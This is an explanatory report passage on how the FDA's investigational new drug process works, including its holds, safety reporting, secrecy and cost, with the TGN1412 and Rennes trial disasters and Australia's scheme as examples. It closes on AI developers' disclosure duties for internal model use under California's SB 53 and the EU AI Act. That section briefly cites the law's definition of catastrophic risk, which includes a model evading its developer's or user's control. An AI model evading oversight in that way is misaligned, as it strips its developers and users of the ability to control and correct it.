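The same two steps apply to important changes in a trial that is already running. In Phase 1, these are changes that significantly affect participants' safety, such as raising the dose, lengthening exposure, adding many more participants or dropping a safety test. In later phases, the sponsor must also file changes that significantly affect the trial's scope or scientific quality, such as removing a control group. Smaller changes to a Phase 1 design can wait for the annual report. If participants face an apparent immediate hazard, the sponsor may change the protocol at once to remove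 it and notify the FDA afterwards.

This is stricter than in 1983, when a sponsor could change a trial's direction considerably without advance notice. But the compulsory wait still comes at the beginning, when the fewest people are taking the drug. A first trial in 24 volunteers must wait 30 days, but a later one in 2,000 patients may start as soon as the sponsor has filed the protocol and the ethics board has approved it. The FDA can put the later trial on hold, but some patients may already have taken the drug by the time a reviewer finds a problem.

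There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because by the later trial the FDA has had the drug's file for years and people have already taken the drug under observation. The risk to each new patient is therefore usually easier to judge. The agency also offers sponsors a meeting at the end of Phase 2 to consider whether moving to Phase 3 is safe. The sponsor should send its plans and results at least a month ahead. The meeting is optional, and under Part 312 it is not meant to delay the next phase. But sponsors have a good reason to attend, because if they run their trials as agreed there, the FDA will presume that the design is good enough to support approval, unless the science changes significantly.

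To revive an inactive IND, a sponsor must submit an updated plan and protocols, then wait another 30 days. The FDA can make an IND inactive if no new subjects have entered a trial for two years, or if every trial has been on hold for a year.

### One drug, two calendars

The sponsor of drug K wants to give it to 24 healthy volunteers, starting at 25 milligrams. Some rats given high doses had liver damage. The protocol includes regular blood tests for liver damage in the first version of this example and omits them in the second.

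| Date in 2027 | Cleared | Held, then released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The FDA receives the IND | The FDA receives the IND |
| 11 March | A reviewer asks about the liver tests and the sponsor explains them | A reviewer asks about the liver tests and the sponsor has no adequate answer |
| 29 March | The FDA has raised no objection | The FDA telephones to impose a hold |
| 31 March | The IND takes effect and recruitment may begin | Nobody may take the drug |
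| 19 April | The first volunteer takes K | The FDA sends its written explanation, nine days before the deadline |
| 17 May | Other volunteers take higher doses | The sponsor adds the tests, lowers the top dose and sends a complete response |
| 10 June | The trial continues | The FDA lifts the hold and recruitment may begin |
| 29 June | The trial continues | The first volunteer takes K |

The hold delays the sponsor by 71 days. The sponsor spends most of that time waiting for the FDA's letter and preparing its response, which the FDA then reviews in 24 days. The FDA had until 16 June to reply. If it had missed that deadline, the volunteers would have had to keep waiting, whereas in the first version the trial could go ahead because the FDA had not objected by 31 March.

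The ethics board can review the trial during March. Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities*, a guide from a company that runs such boards, explains that sponsors may submit a trial for ethics review before the IND takes effect but may not recruit until it does, even if the board has approved the trial. This is why the first dose in the example comes almost three weeks after the IND takes effect. If the FDA had written on 22 March that the trial could begin, recruitment could have started nine days earlier.

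Suppose the cleared trial ends in November and K looks safe enough to try in 150 patients with chronic pain. The ethics board approves the Phase 2 protocol on 24 November. The sponsor sends it to the FDA on 1 December and may start the trial that day.

### Attempts to shorten the process

The FDA is now testing a change to what happens before the 30 days begin. Sponsors usually get one advisory meeting with the agency before they file, and the FDA's advice isn't binding. FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) proposed pairing sponsors with research institutions, such as university hospitals, that would help them prepare the IND. The FDA would comment on the animal data, the manufacturing data and the trial plan as each was ready. The 30 days would start only when the last part arrived, but the agency might clear the trial early because it would already have seen most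 of the material. The institutions would only advise, and the FDA alone would decide on holds.

Wicks (2026) points out in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the pilot leaves the formal 30-day review unchanged. It could still alter how the review works. FDA officials have said they intend to "stay true" to the advice they give along the way, and a reviewer who has endorsed a sponsor's animal studies in May will find it harder to object to them in September. Wicks also asks whether the extra meetings will reduce the FDA's work or only move it earlier. The FDA (2026) opened the pilot to applications on 15 September and aims to choose participants by 18 December.

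In August, Rep. Auchincloss's office (2026) described a draft House bill that would go further and have outside organisations oversee some lower-risk Phase 1 trials. The bill would test whether the decision to let such a trial begin could move out of the FDA altogether, a change much like the one supporters of the "dual track" system wanted in 1987.

The FDA's budget proposal for 2027 also asks Congress for a "Clinical Trial Notification Pathway" as an alternative to the IND, according to the NSCEB, a congressional commission on biotechnology. RAPS describes it as an optional, faster route for companies running Phase 1 trials in the United States. Legally, an IND is already a notice, so the proposed name suggests the FDA thinks the existing process has come to work more like a request for permission.

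## Who sees the filing, and what must be reported afterwards?

The FDA usually learns of a new drug at least a month before anyone takes it, but it doesn't tell the public. Section 312.130 of the IND rules bars the agency from disclosing that an IND exists unless someone has already disclosed or acknowledged it publicly. If a reporter asks whether a company is testing drug K, the FDA will neither confirm nor deny it. If the company has announced its IND in a press release, the FDA may confirm that the IND exists, but it still won't release the file.

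The contents of the file fall under section 314.430, the confidentiality rule for marketing applications. Once the FDA approves a drug, it can release most of the safety and effectiveness data, but not manufacturing methods or other trade secrets. Before approval, it may release only selected summaries, for example when an outside advisory committee discusses the drug in public. If a sponsor abandons a drug, anyone may in principle request the safety data, but companies have persuaded courts to keep such files confidential.

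Lurie and Zieve (2006), in *Sometimes the Silence Can Be Like the Thunder*, summed up the FDA's general approach as no disclosure until and unless it approves the drug. Most investigational drugs are never approved. Lurie and Zieve both worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that has repeatedly sued the agency for records.

There are two small exceptions. A person who has taken an experimental drug may ask the FDA for any safety report about its use in them. And when investigators cannot obtain consent for emergency research, as in some trials on unconscious patients, the sponsor must publicly disclose the plans and risks beforehand, and anyone can request that information from the FDA.

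### The ethics board and the volunteers

Two other groups learn about the risks before the first dose. One is the ethics board, formally called an institutional review board. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it is one type of panel responsible for protecting the rights, safety and well-being of trial subjects. Part 56 of the FDA's rules requires the board to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not take part in reviewing a project where they have a conflict of interest.

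The board reads the protocol, the investigator's brochure and the consent form. It doesn't normally get the full manufacturing and animal data that the FDA receives. It has to decide whether the investigators have kept the risks as low as they can, and whether those risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge to be gained. It can approve the trial, demand changes or refuse, and the hospital's management cannot overrule a refusal.

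Unlike the FDA's review, the board's has no deadline after which the trial may start by default, so a drug trial needs explicit permission from the board but not from the government. The board's independence is limited, however, because some boards belong to companies that sponsors pay for reviews, and a sponsor may take a rejected trial to another board.

Volunteers are the other group, and Part 50 requires the investigator to tell them that the trial is research, what it is for, how long it will last and which procedures are experimental. The investigator must also describe the foreseeable risks, any expected benefits and any alternative treatments. If the trial involves more than minimal risk, the investigator must tell volunteers whether they would get treatment or compensation if injured. For a first human trial, the investigator should normally also tell them that the drug may carry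 risks nobody can yet foresee.

A volunteer for the drug K trial might therefore learn about the liver damage in rats from the consent form. They can refuse to take part, or leave at any time, without penalty or loss of benefits they are otherwise entitled to. But they can't block the whole trial, as the ethics board can.

### Reports once the trial is running

After the trial begins, the sponsor owes the FDA three main kinds of report.

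| Report | What sets it off | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-day report | An unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction | 7 calendar days after the sponsor first receives the information | FDA |
| 15-day report | A potential serious risk | 15 calendar days after the sponsor determines that the information qualifies | FDA and all investigators to whom the sponsor supplies the drug |
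| Annual report | The anniversary of the IND taking effect | Within 60 days of the anniversary | FDA |

Trials produce a great many medical events that have nothing to do with the drug. People catch flu, break bones and have heart attacks. The eCFR's *IND safety reporting* calls anything of this sort an adverse event if it is associated with the use of the drug, "whether or not considered drug related". An event in the trial qualifies for a 15-day report if it meets three conditions:

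- It is serious, meaning that it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting or significant disability, or a birth defect. An event that needs treatment to prevent one of these can also count.
- It is unexpected, meaning that the investigator's brochure doesn't list it, or lists it only in a milder or less specific form.
- There is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it.

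Suppose the brochure for drug K lists hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, as a side effect. If a volunteer is hospitalized with hepatitis, the event is serious and K may well have caused it, but the sponsor doesn't have to send a 15-day report about that one case because the brochure already lists hepatitis. If another volunteer develops hepatic necrosis, in which liver tissue dies, the sponsor must report it, because necrosis is more severe than anything in the brochure. One case is enough evidence of a causal link, since liver injury of this kind is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs. If the volunteer is at immediate risk of death, the 7-day deadline applies.

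An event counts as "expected" only if the brochure mentions it as occurring with the drug under test, not merely with similar drugs.

Causation is harder to judge when the event is common among such patients even without the drug. If one person has a heart attack in a trial of 2,000 elderly patients, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the drug caused it. The sponsor must compare the groups and report if heart attacks are more frequent among patients taking the drug.

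The sponsor must also send a 15-day report if animal tests or other studies suggest a significant risk to people, even if someone else ran them. The same applies if a known serious reaction occurs markedly more often than listed in the brochure or protocol. So further cases of hepatitis in the drug K trial could eventually require a report.

The 7-day deadline runs from when the sponsor receives the information, but the 15-day deadline starts only when the sponsor decides that the information qualifies, so a sponsor that is slow to see a connection gets more time. The rules partly counter this by requiring sponsors to review all safety information promptly, including foreign reports, and to compare each new case with earlier ones. They also let a sponsor report a reaction while denying that the drug caused it, which removes one reason to withhold a report. If a sponsor fails to investigate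 and report serious unexpected events promptly, the FDA can propose to terminate the IND.

The ethics board also hears about new dangers, though usually from the investigators. UC Irvine, a university that runs clinical trials, treats every kind of finding that requires a 15-day report as an unanticipated problem, which its board must review.

The annual report covers what the urgent reports leave out. For each study, the sponsor states how many people it planned to include, how many joined and how many dropped out. It lists every participant who died, with the cause of death, and everyone who dropped out in association with an adverse event, "whether or not thought to be drug related". The sponsor also summarises the most frequent and most serious adverse events, new animal results and significant manufacturing changes, and describes its plan for the coming year. The IND for drug K took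 effect on 31 March 2027, so its first annual report would be due by 30 May 2028.

In *Investigational New Drug Application Annual Reporting* (2022), the FDA proposed replacing this report with a "development safety update report" in an internationally recognised format. The old requirement was still in force in mid-2026.

### When the public finds out

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to register most controlled trials of FDA-regulated drugs on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Phase 1 trials are exempt. Sponsors have until 21 days after the first participant enrols to register a trial, so even a Phase 2 trial can begin before the public can look it up.

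In the drug K example, the FDA received the IND on 1 March 2027 and the Phase 1 trial ran from April to November, but neither required a public entry. If the first Phase 2 patient enrols on 1 December, the sponsor must register that trial by 22 December, almost ten months after the FDA received the IND. Had K failed in Phase 1, the law would never have required an entry. Many drugs stop at that stage, so the regulator can know about many human experiments that the public may never hear of.

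Many Phase 1 trials do appear in the database. NIH requires registration of every trial it funds, whatever the phase, and leading medical journals won't normally publish a trial that the sponsor failed to register before enrolling people. But a company that pays for its own Phase 1 trial and doesn't want to publish it can avoid both requirements.

Results are due later still, generally within a year after the sponsor of a covered trial finishes collecting data on the main outcome. The sponsor may delay for up to two more years if it is still seeking the drug's first approval. Compliance is patchy. In 2026 the FDA asked 2,200 drug developers to publish their trial results, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, complained that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" far too often.

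### The argument over secrecy

A sponsor that withdraws an IND for safety reasons must promptly explain why to the FDA, its investigators and the ethics boards. It has no duty to tell anyone working on a related drug, so another company may unknowingly test something similar.

In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food & Drug Administration* (1999), federal appeals judges Ginsburg and Garland disagreed about whether that danger should count. Public Citizen had used the Freedom of Information Act to request records on drugs whose trials had stopped because of deaths, injuries or safety concerns. The dispute narrowed to five INDs from the drug company Schering. Public Citizen said competitors would not want to copy studies that showed a drug to be hazardous, so releasing them could hardly hurt Schering.

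Schering's evidence showed why data on a failed drug can still be worth keeping secret. Three of the INDs concerned an antifungal medicine, and the company had used what it learned from them to design a successor that had just entered human trials. A rival with the same data could have skipped much of that work. Another IND was for an asthma drug whose unexpected effects in testing suggested that it worked differently from how Schering had assumed. Those effects could have pointed competitors towards the company's current research.

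Ginsburg, writing for the court, held that the FDA could withhold confidential information in these four files. The agency had to release the fifth because Schering had offered only general claims of harm. The court refused to weigh the safety of future volunteers against Schering's losses because it saw the Act's purpose as showing the public what the government was doing. It added that if a competitor proposed a trial that posed a danger the FDA already knew about, the agency "could and presumably would refuse" to let it begin.

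There is some reason to doubt that assumption. Earlier in the same case, the FDA had found 230 INDs that had safety reports and that either the sponsor had withdrawn or the agency had terminated or put on hold. It told the court that it couldn't say which had stopped for safety reasons without an unduly burdensome manual search. Individual reviewers may well remember a dangerous drug, and the FDA's records may have improved since the 1990s. But if the FDA still needs a manual search to find drugs that failed for safety reasons, it may not spot a repeat within 30 days. Even if it does, the second company has already paid for the animal work, and the FDA can't put a hold on a trial that is run entirely abroad without an IND.

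Garland agreed with the result but thought the court should not have ruled out weighing public safety, especially when the parties had barely argued the point. Under the majority's reading, a company's competitive losses would justify withholding the records even if publishing them were the only way to save lives. Garland also thought the records might show whether the FDA was in fact blocking repeat trials.

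In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier for companies to establish that information is confidential by dropping the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. Information can now count as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to as well.

The other argument for secrecy is that companies will speak less frankly to a regulator that might publish what they say. In June 2026, RAPS reported a lawyer's warning that publishing the FDA's rejection letters for marketing applications could hinder the agency's discussions with sponsors. The argument is weaker for the IND itself, because a sponsor that leaves out required information risks a hold. It is stronger for optional meetings and early questions, where a nervous company can say less. Courts haven't always accepted the argument.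 When the FDA fought to withhold the plan for a safety study of the diabetes drug metformin, the judge found that the agency had offered no evidence, not even its own experience, that disclosure would make information harder to get. Lurie and Zieve report that two independent experts thought publication was unlikely to harm the manufacturer.

Hiding a filing's existence is harder to justify, since companies often announce it themselves. FDA researchers examined 249 marketing applications from 2010 to 2016 and found that companies had disclosed 222 of them, typically within a week, according to CSPI's *The filing of new drug applications, generally kept secret by FDA*. CSPI is a consumer advocacy group that favours more disclosure. The figures don't cover INDs, which companies may have less reason to announce. In a later paper, CSPI (2026) argued that acknowledging pending marketing applications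 would help the FDA correct misinformation about drugs under review. It also suggested disclosing investigational products, which could make it possible to publish clinical holds.

The FDA has become somewhat more open at the marketing stage, but not steadily. It began publishing rejection letters for unapproved drugs in 2025, then stopped in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company objected. It released 14 more in July (Fierce Biotech, 2026) but appeared to have paused again by November (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). A planned rule would end the presumption that the existence of a marketing application is confidential, but as RAPS describes it, the rule would not cover INDs.

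In 2001 the FDA proposed publishing safety data and trial plans from INDs for gene therapy and for transplants of animal tissue into people. According to BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure*, the agency was concerned that transplant recipients might pass infections to the public, and that gene therapy might accidentally alter genes that patients hand down to their children. A volunteer can't consent to those risks on other people's behalf, and the FDA thought that only public discussion could deal with them. It withdrew the proposal in 2016 without putting it into effect, as reported in FDAnews' *FDA Withdraws Rule Proposing Public Disclosure of IND Data from Gene Therapies* (2016).

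## Does the early check prevent harm, and what does it cost?

No government has directly tested whether the early check prevents harm by having some companies file INDs and letting others dose people without filing. The indirect evidence suggests that the FDA objects to about one new IND in eleven and that early trials seldom cause serious injury, but it can't show how much those objections help keep injuries rare. The costs are easier to see, and most come from preparing the filing rather than from the 30-day wait.

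### How often the FDA stops a trial

Lapteva and Pariser (2016) examined every initial IND that the FDA's main drug centre received in fiscal year 2013. The centre put 125 of the 1,410 filings (8.9 percent) on hold within the first 30 days. Reviewers objected most often to the manufacturing data, then to the clinical plan, and least often to the animal results. The hold rate was similar for companies and academic researchers, and for rare and common diseases. More than half of the held INDs became active within a year.

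At that rate, the FDA would let 911 of every 1,000 new filings go ahead on time and hold 89. At least 45 of the 89 would become active within a year, leaving at most 44 stopped for longer.

These figures are now 13 years old, but people still use them in arguments. The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical products, relies on them in *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), a public comment opposing the FDA's new pilot. The nonprofit also asks the agency to publish current data.

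The 44 stalled filings can't be counted as 44 disasters avoided, because some sponsors probably ran out of money or interest, and a tablet whose shelf life nobody has checked may be harmless. But the hold rate leaves out sponsors that withdrew after a discouraging phone call and drugs that companies never filed because they expected a hold. The rate could be low because sponsors prepare for the check, or because reviewers rarely notice problems.

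Data on cancer drugs give a slightly better idea of what reviewers catch. The FDA analysed 956 cancer products whose sponsors filed INDs from 2014 to 2017 and found it had put 75 of them, about 8 percent, on hold, according to an article reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2024). Two thirds of those holds came before Phase 1 began, usually over safety, the first dose, the plan for raising it, or who could join the trial. Such problems can hurt the first volunteer, so it matters that reviewers raised them before the trial began.

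More recent figures are counts of holds, which are hard to turn into rates. The drug centre imposed 380 holds in the 2022 fiscal year, 121 of them partial, up from 234 in 2018, according to the Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline While Those For Drugs* (2023). The Pink Sheet gives another 115 for the biologics centre, for a total of 495. The Wall Street Journal, also using FDA records, counted 747 across the agency in 2022, so the two must be counting different things. The Journal also found that holds rose by 66 percent from 2014 to 2021 while applications rose by 43 percent, or about 16 percent more holds per application.

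The FDA can hold trials under old INDs as well as new ones, so dividing holds by new filings would overstate the chance that a new trial gets stopped. The drug centre received 1,960 new INDs in 2025, according to the FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*, but 15,124 INDs had some activity that year.

The number of holds can also fall without the agency becoming more lenient. RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) reports that holds on cell and gene therapies dropped from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022, and that an official at the biologics centre attributed the general decline in its holds partly to earlier contact with sponsors.

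### How much harm early trials do

The largest careful count of adverse events comes from Emanuel and colleagues (2015), who pooled 394 Phase 1 trials of non-cancer drugs in healthy volunteers. Pfizer ran the trials at its own units in Belgium, Singapore and the United States. Of the 11,028 people who took a study drug, about two thirds had an adverse event, mostly a mild one such as a headache. There were 34 serious adverse events, or about 3 per 1,000 people, and no deaths.

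By the usual statistical rule of thumb, no deaths among 11,000 people is compatible with a true risk of death of up to about 1 in 3,700. A large, experienced company also ran the trials. But *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* (Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues, 2018) likewise describes serious events in such trials as rare, though it points to examples of severe toxicity. Counting by trial misses the cumulative risk to people who volunteer repeatedly for the fee, and *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* notes that little is known about that risk.

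Government review may not be the reason for these low numbers. Every one of those trials also had an ethics board, low starting doses, healthy and carefully screened subjects, doctors on hand, and a sponsor that would face lawsuits and ruined plans if somebody died. Those safeguards might have kept people safe without the regulator. Separating the effects would require a similar group of trials that no regulator had reviewed.

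Such a comparison would have to be large. If removing the FDA's review doubled the rate of serious events from 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000, a study would need about 7,500 volunteers under each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. A typical Phase 1 trial has 20 to 100 volunteers, so a country could loosen its rules and double the risk without anyone noticing for years.

### London, 2006

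Regulators have authorised trials that went badly wrong. TGN1412 was an antibody from a small German company, TeGenero, meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease by activating T cells, a kind of immune cell. Britain's medicines regulator and an ethics committee approved the first human trial. On 13 March 2006, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. Within about 90 minutes, all six men given the drug had a massive release of inflammatory chemicals, and their organs began to fail. They all survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

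The starting dose looked very cautious. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram, which the FDA's standard method converts to a human equivalent of about 16. Dividing by the usual safety factor of 10 gives a maximum starting dose of 1.6 milligrams per kilogram. TeGenero chose 0.1, one sixteenth of that. The regulator's investigation found no fault in how the drug was made or given.

The reviewers were wrong to rely on the monkey tests. Scientists later found that the monkeys' memory T cells lack the surface molecule that TGN1412 binds to, which human memory T cells carry. The drug was designed to switch on the immune system directly, so it warranted more caution than the animal data suggested. The trial unit also dosed the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before the first became seriously ill. If the unit had waited a day after dosing the first man, probably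 only he would have been injured.

An expert group appointed by the British government recommended longer gaps between dosing the first volunteers and a different way of choosing the starting dose for risky drugs. The sponsor estimates the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, instead of starting from the highest dose that seems harmless in animals. European guidance adopted this approach in 2007. The approach is still developing, and the FDA has drafted guidance on estimating that dose with computer models.

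For drugs that act on the immune system, the more cautious method often produces starting doses too low to treat anyone, followed by a long and expensive series of increases, according to a 2024 analysis described in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's June 2026 report, *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States*. In a cancer trial, patients can therefore receive a dose that has almost no chance of helping them.

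### Rennes, 2016

The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474, which blocked an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. Bial hoped it would relieve pain, among other things. Other companies had tested drugs against the same enzyme in people without causing serious harm. France's medicines regulator authorised the trial in June 2015, and an ethics committee approved it.

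The first human doses, which were single doses of up to 100 milligrams and daily doses of up to 20 milligrams for ten days, caused no alarm. In January 2016, six men began taking 50 milligrams a day. One fell ill on the fifth day and went to hospital that evening. The next morning, the trial unit gave the other five their sixth dose without first finding out how he was. He died a week later, and four of the others had neurological symptoms.

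French health inspectors criticised the unit for continuing the dosing and for not telling the remaining volunteers what had happened. They also criticised it for not informing the regulator until 14 January, four days after the man went to hospital. American rules would have allowed seven days, so a deadline like the FDA's would not have stopped that sixth dose, which only people at the site could have prevented.

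The regulator's own expert committee questioned the trial plan as well. The drug blocked its target enzyme almost completely at doses far below 50 milligrams, so there was little reason to go that high, and the jump from 20 to 50 was large. At high doses the drug probably acted on something else. In 2017, researchers testing it on human cells found that it blocked several other enzymes that process fats.

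Under revised European guidance, in force from 2018, sponsors should justify their highest dose as well as their first, set stopping rules in advance, and use each group's results to decide on the next. The useful information about BIA 10-2474 came during the trial, after the regulator had made its decision. The FDA's 30-day wait has the same limitation, because it comes before anyone knows how people react to the drug.

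The London and Rennes disasters show that a regulator can have a file, and time to read it, and still miss what matters. They don't show that early review is useless, because reviewers may have stopped other dangerous trials, which nobody can identify because they never happened.

### Australia's lighter scheme

Under Australia's Clinical Trial Notification scheme, a sponsor tells the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), that it will run a trial of an unapproved drug. The TGA acknowledges the notice within 5 to 10 business days without assessing any data. The trial may begin once an ethics committee and the host institution have agreed.

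Australia's notification scheme, sometimes cited as proof that early trials don't need a government check, still relies on ethics committees to review the science. These committees examine animal data as well as consent forms, and the commercial ones have the staff for it. American ethics boards don't normally see the full animal and manufacturing data, so if the United States copied the notification scheme without the committees, nobody would review those data. Australia's regulator, the TGA, must still approve trials of the highest-risk cell and tissue products, as well as trials whose ethics committee lacks the expertise to judge the drug.

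According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, trials start 6 to 12 weeks after the notification. In the United States, the median time to get a trial running is 4.4 months at independent sites and 8.1 months at academic centres. These figures may not start from the same point, but the two American medians differ by nearly four months even though both kinds of site work under the same 30-day rule.

The foundation's comparison of several countries makes it even harder to blame the wait:

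| Route | Government review before the trial | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, IND | 30 days | Median of 4.4 or 8.1 months to get a trial running, depending on the site |
| Australia, notification | None | 6 to 12 weeks from notification |
| Japan | 30 days | About 70 days for roughly half of Phase 1 trials |
| China, standard route | 60 working days, or 30 for some innovative drugs | Average of 67 days from the lead site's ethics approval to the first participant |

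China still attracts early trials, although its ordinary wait to start one is longer than America's, and even its fast track takes 30 working days, or about six weeks.

Safety is much less well documented. The foundation's country comparison covers speed, cost and tax but not injuries. Even a long Australian record without a disaster would be weak evidence of safety, since events like London and Rennes are rare. The trials are also not a random sample, because sponsors choose which drugs to take to Australia and some of the riskiest must go through the approval route.

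Cost differences also complicate the comparison. Phase 1 trials cost about 28 percent less in Australia than in the United States before tax incentives, and the Australian government then refunds 43.5 percent of eligible spending, even to companies with no revenue. A trial that costs $2 million in Australia would cost about $2.8 million in the United States. If all the spending is eligible, the refund is $870,000. Leaving American tax credits aside, that is more than half of the total saving, and it is unrelated to who reviews the drug.

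### What the filing costs

The animal safety studies for an IND typically take 12 to 18 months. The sponsor works on its manufacturing data at the same time. In a 2013 benchmark, the average cost of fully characterising a product was $3.1 million, rising to $20 million for complex ones. A responsible company would do some of this work even if no regulator asked, so the IND's extra burden is only the work the sponsor adds to satisfy the FDA. Nobody has a good estimate of that burden, but the FDA has claimed that clearer manufacturing requirements could save 6 to 12 months, which suggests it is large for some companies.

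The 30-day wait is about 1 percent of the median clinical development time for innovative drugs, which the National Center for Health Research puts at 8.3 years. The center argues that the FDA hasn't shown its review to be a major barrier. FDA officials partly agreed at an August webinar on the new pilot, where, according to Wicks, they acknowledged that some of the biggest savings may come from steps after the review, such as site contracts.

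The delay can still matter more to a small company than the 1 percent figure suggests. Investors often wait for the first human data before funding further work, and companies with no revenue started 68 percent of all trials in 2025. A hold can scare those investors off even if the FDA only wants another document. People at the Reagan-Udall roundtable suggested calling such a hold a "notice of additional information requested" when nobody has taken the drug yet. They also said some trial sites refuse to start without a letter from the FDA, although the law doesn't require one.

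The review can also make a trial worse, because regulators can make dosing mistakes too. One participant described a children's trial in which the FDA insisted on a higher starting dose than the sponsor had proposed, so that every child might benefit. The second and third groups developed reversible toxic effects, and the trial was then on hold for almost a year. This is one unnamed company's account.

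These complaints come from an interested party. The biotechnology industry's trade association paid for the roundtable and helped organise it, although Congress created the Reagan-Udall Foundation as an independent nonprofit to support the FDA.

The most politically powerful complaint is that trials are moving abroad. According to the FDA, China overtook the United States in its share of the world's Phase 1 trials in 2021. Karim Mikhail, the agency's acting head of biologics, has said that trials take nine months in China but may take up to two years in America. When trials leave, the FDA loses some of its ability to oversee safety, so a rule strict enough to drive them out could leave the agency knowing less.

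But much of China's growth comes from Chinese companies rather than from American trials moving there. Chinese companies accounted for 77 percent of the trials started in China in 2025, and American companies for 11 percent. Australia is the better example of trials moving. The number of Phase 1 cancer trials started there rose from 18 in 2012 to 75 in 2022, and small North American companies sponsored most of them. Australia also offers a large tax refund, so it is hard to say how many went there to avoid the IND.

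### Notice, waiting and the power to stop

Notice is the easiest to justify, because it is little burden and helps when something goes wrong elsewhere. After the death in Rennes, the FDA reviewed the safety data on similar drugs being tested in the United States and concluded in August 2016 that the danger was specific to BIA 10-2474. It could do this because the sponsors had filed INDs. In 1961, by contrast, it didn't know which doctors had thalidomide tablets.

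Some evidence also supports waiting, mainly the clinical holds on cancer drugs. A reviewer who spots an unsafe starting dose on day 20 can protect the first volunteer only if the trial hasn't begun. But none of the evidence shows that 30 days is the right length. The Reagan-Udall Foundation suggests 14 days for familiar kinds of drug, which would give reviewers more time for unfamiliar ones. That seems sensible if reviewers can tell the two apart. TGN1412 could have passed as familiar because it was an antibody, a type of drug already in wide use by 2006, but its mechanism made it dangerous.

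The power to stop a trial also matters after the waiting period. A third of the cancer holds came after Phase 1 had begun, and in the Rennes trial the danger appeared only after dozens of people had taken the drug. The threat of a hold probably makes sponsors prepare more carefully, but it probably also makes them submit too much information. Reformers would like to keep the careful preparation and reduce the excess information, but it isn't obvious that they can.

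Other current proposals go further than the FDA's pilot, which keeps both the waiting period and the clinical hold. The notification pathway in the agency's budget request would rely more on existing evidence and validated alternatives to traditional tests, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). House appropriators have encouraged a pilot, closer to the Australian model, in which ethics boards at academic medical centres would review lower-risk INDs in place of a full FDA sign-off, according to The FDA Group's *House Appropriators Tell FDA to Accelerate its IND Sign-Off*.

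The National Center for Health Research objects that outside reviewers may depend on the companies they review. In the FDA's pilot, sponsors would eventually pay the institutions that advise them, and the same institution might run the trial and its ethics board. An adviser that wants repeat business has a reason to play down a worrying animal result. The centre wants the FDA to see each adviser's unedited assessment, and to publish the pilot's holds, missed deficiencies and serious adverse events. Those figures would help to identify problems that FDA reviewers catch and outside experts miss.

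## Which uses before public release must AI developers disclose?

No AI law now in force clearly requires developers to tell a government before their staff start using a new model. California requires large developers to publish a general plan for internal use and to send the state periodic summaries of the risks, but they don't have to describe a particular model until they make it available to someone outside the company. The European Union's AI Act may require disclosure earlier, depending on how regulators and courts interpret one paragraph. The US federal government relies on a voluntary scheme that it hasn't published.

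California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, according to an unofficial copy of the text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Most duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers.

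Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model could do some of these things while being used only inside the company that built it.

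Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets "a third party" use the model, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Employees are presumably not a third party, though the law doesn't define the term. A company can therefore have thousands of employees relying on a model without having deployed it. SB 53 has separate, lighter rules for this "internal use".

### Staff testing

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to file anything when its employees first try out an unreleased model. By then, a large developer must have published a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain which capabilities the company would consider dangerous and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. But it covers the company's frontier models in general and need not mention any particular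 one.

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model or system on the market or puts a system into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary by Matteo Pistillo, concludes that this exclusion arguably covers work done before internal deployment.

The EU may still learn of a model this early. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, the computing threshold for "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. A company may well know this before it finishes training. The Commission then knows that the model exists, but not how anyone is using it. If the company never plans to release the model, it could argue that even this duty doesn't apply, for reasons discussed below.

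### Internal use in California

Once staff start using a model for real work, SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, send summaries of its risk assessments to the state, and report certain incidents.

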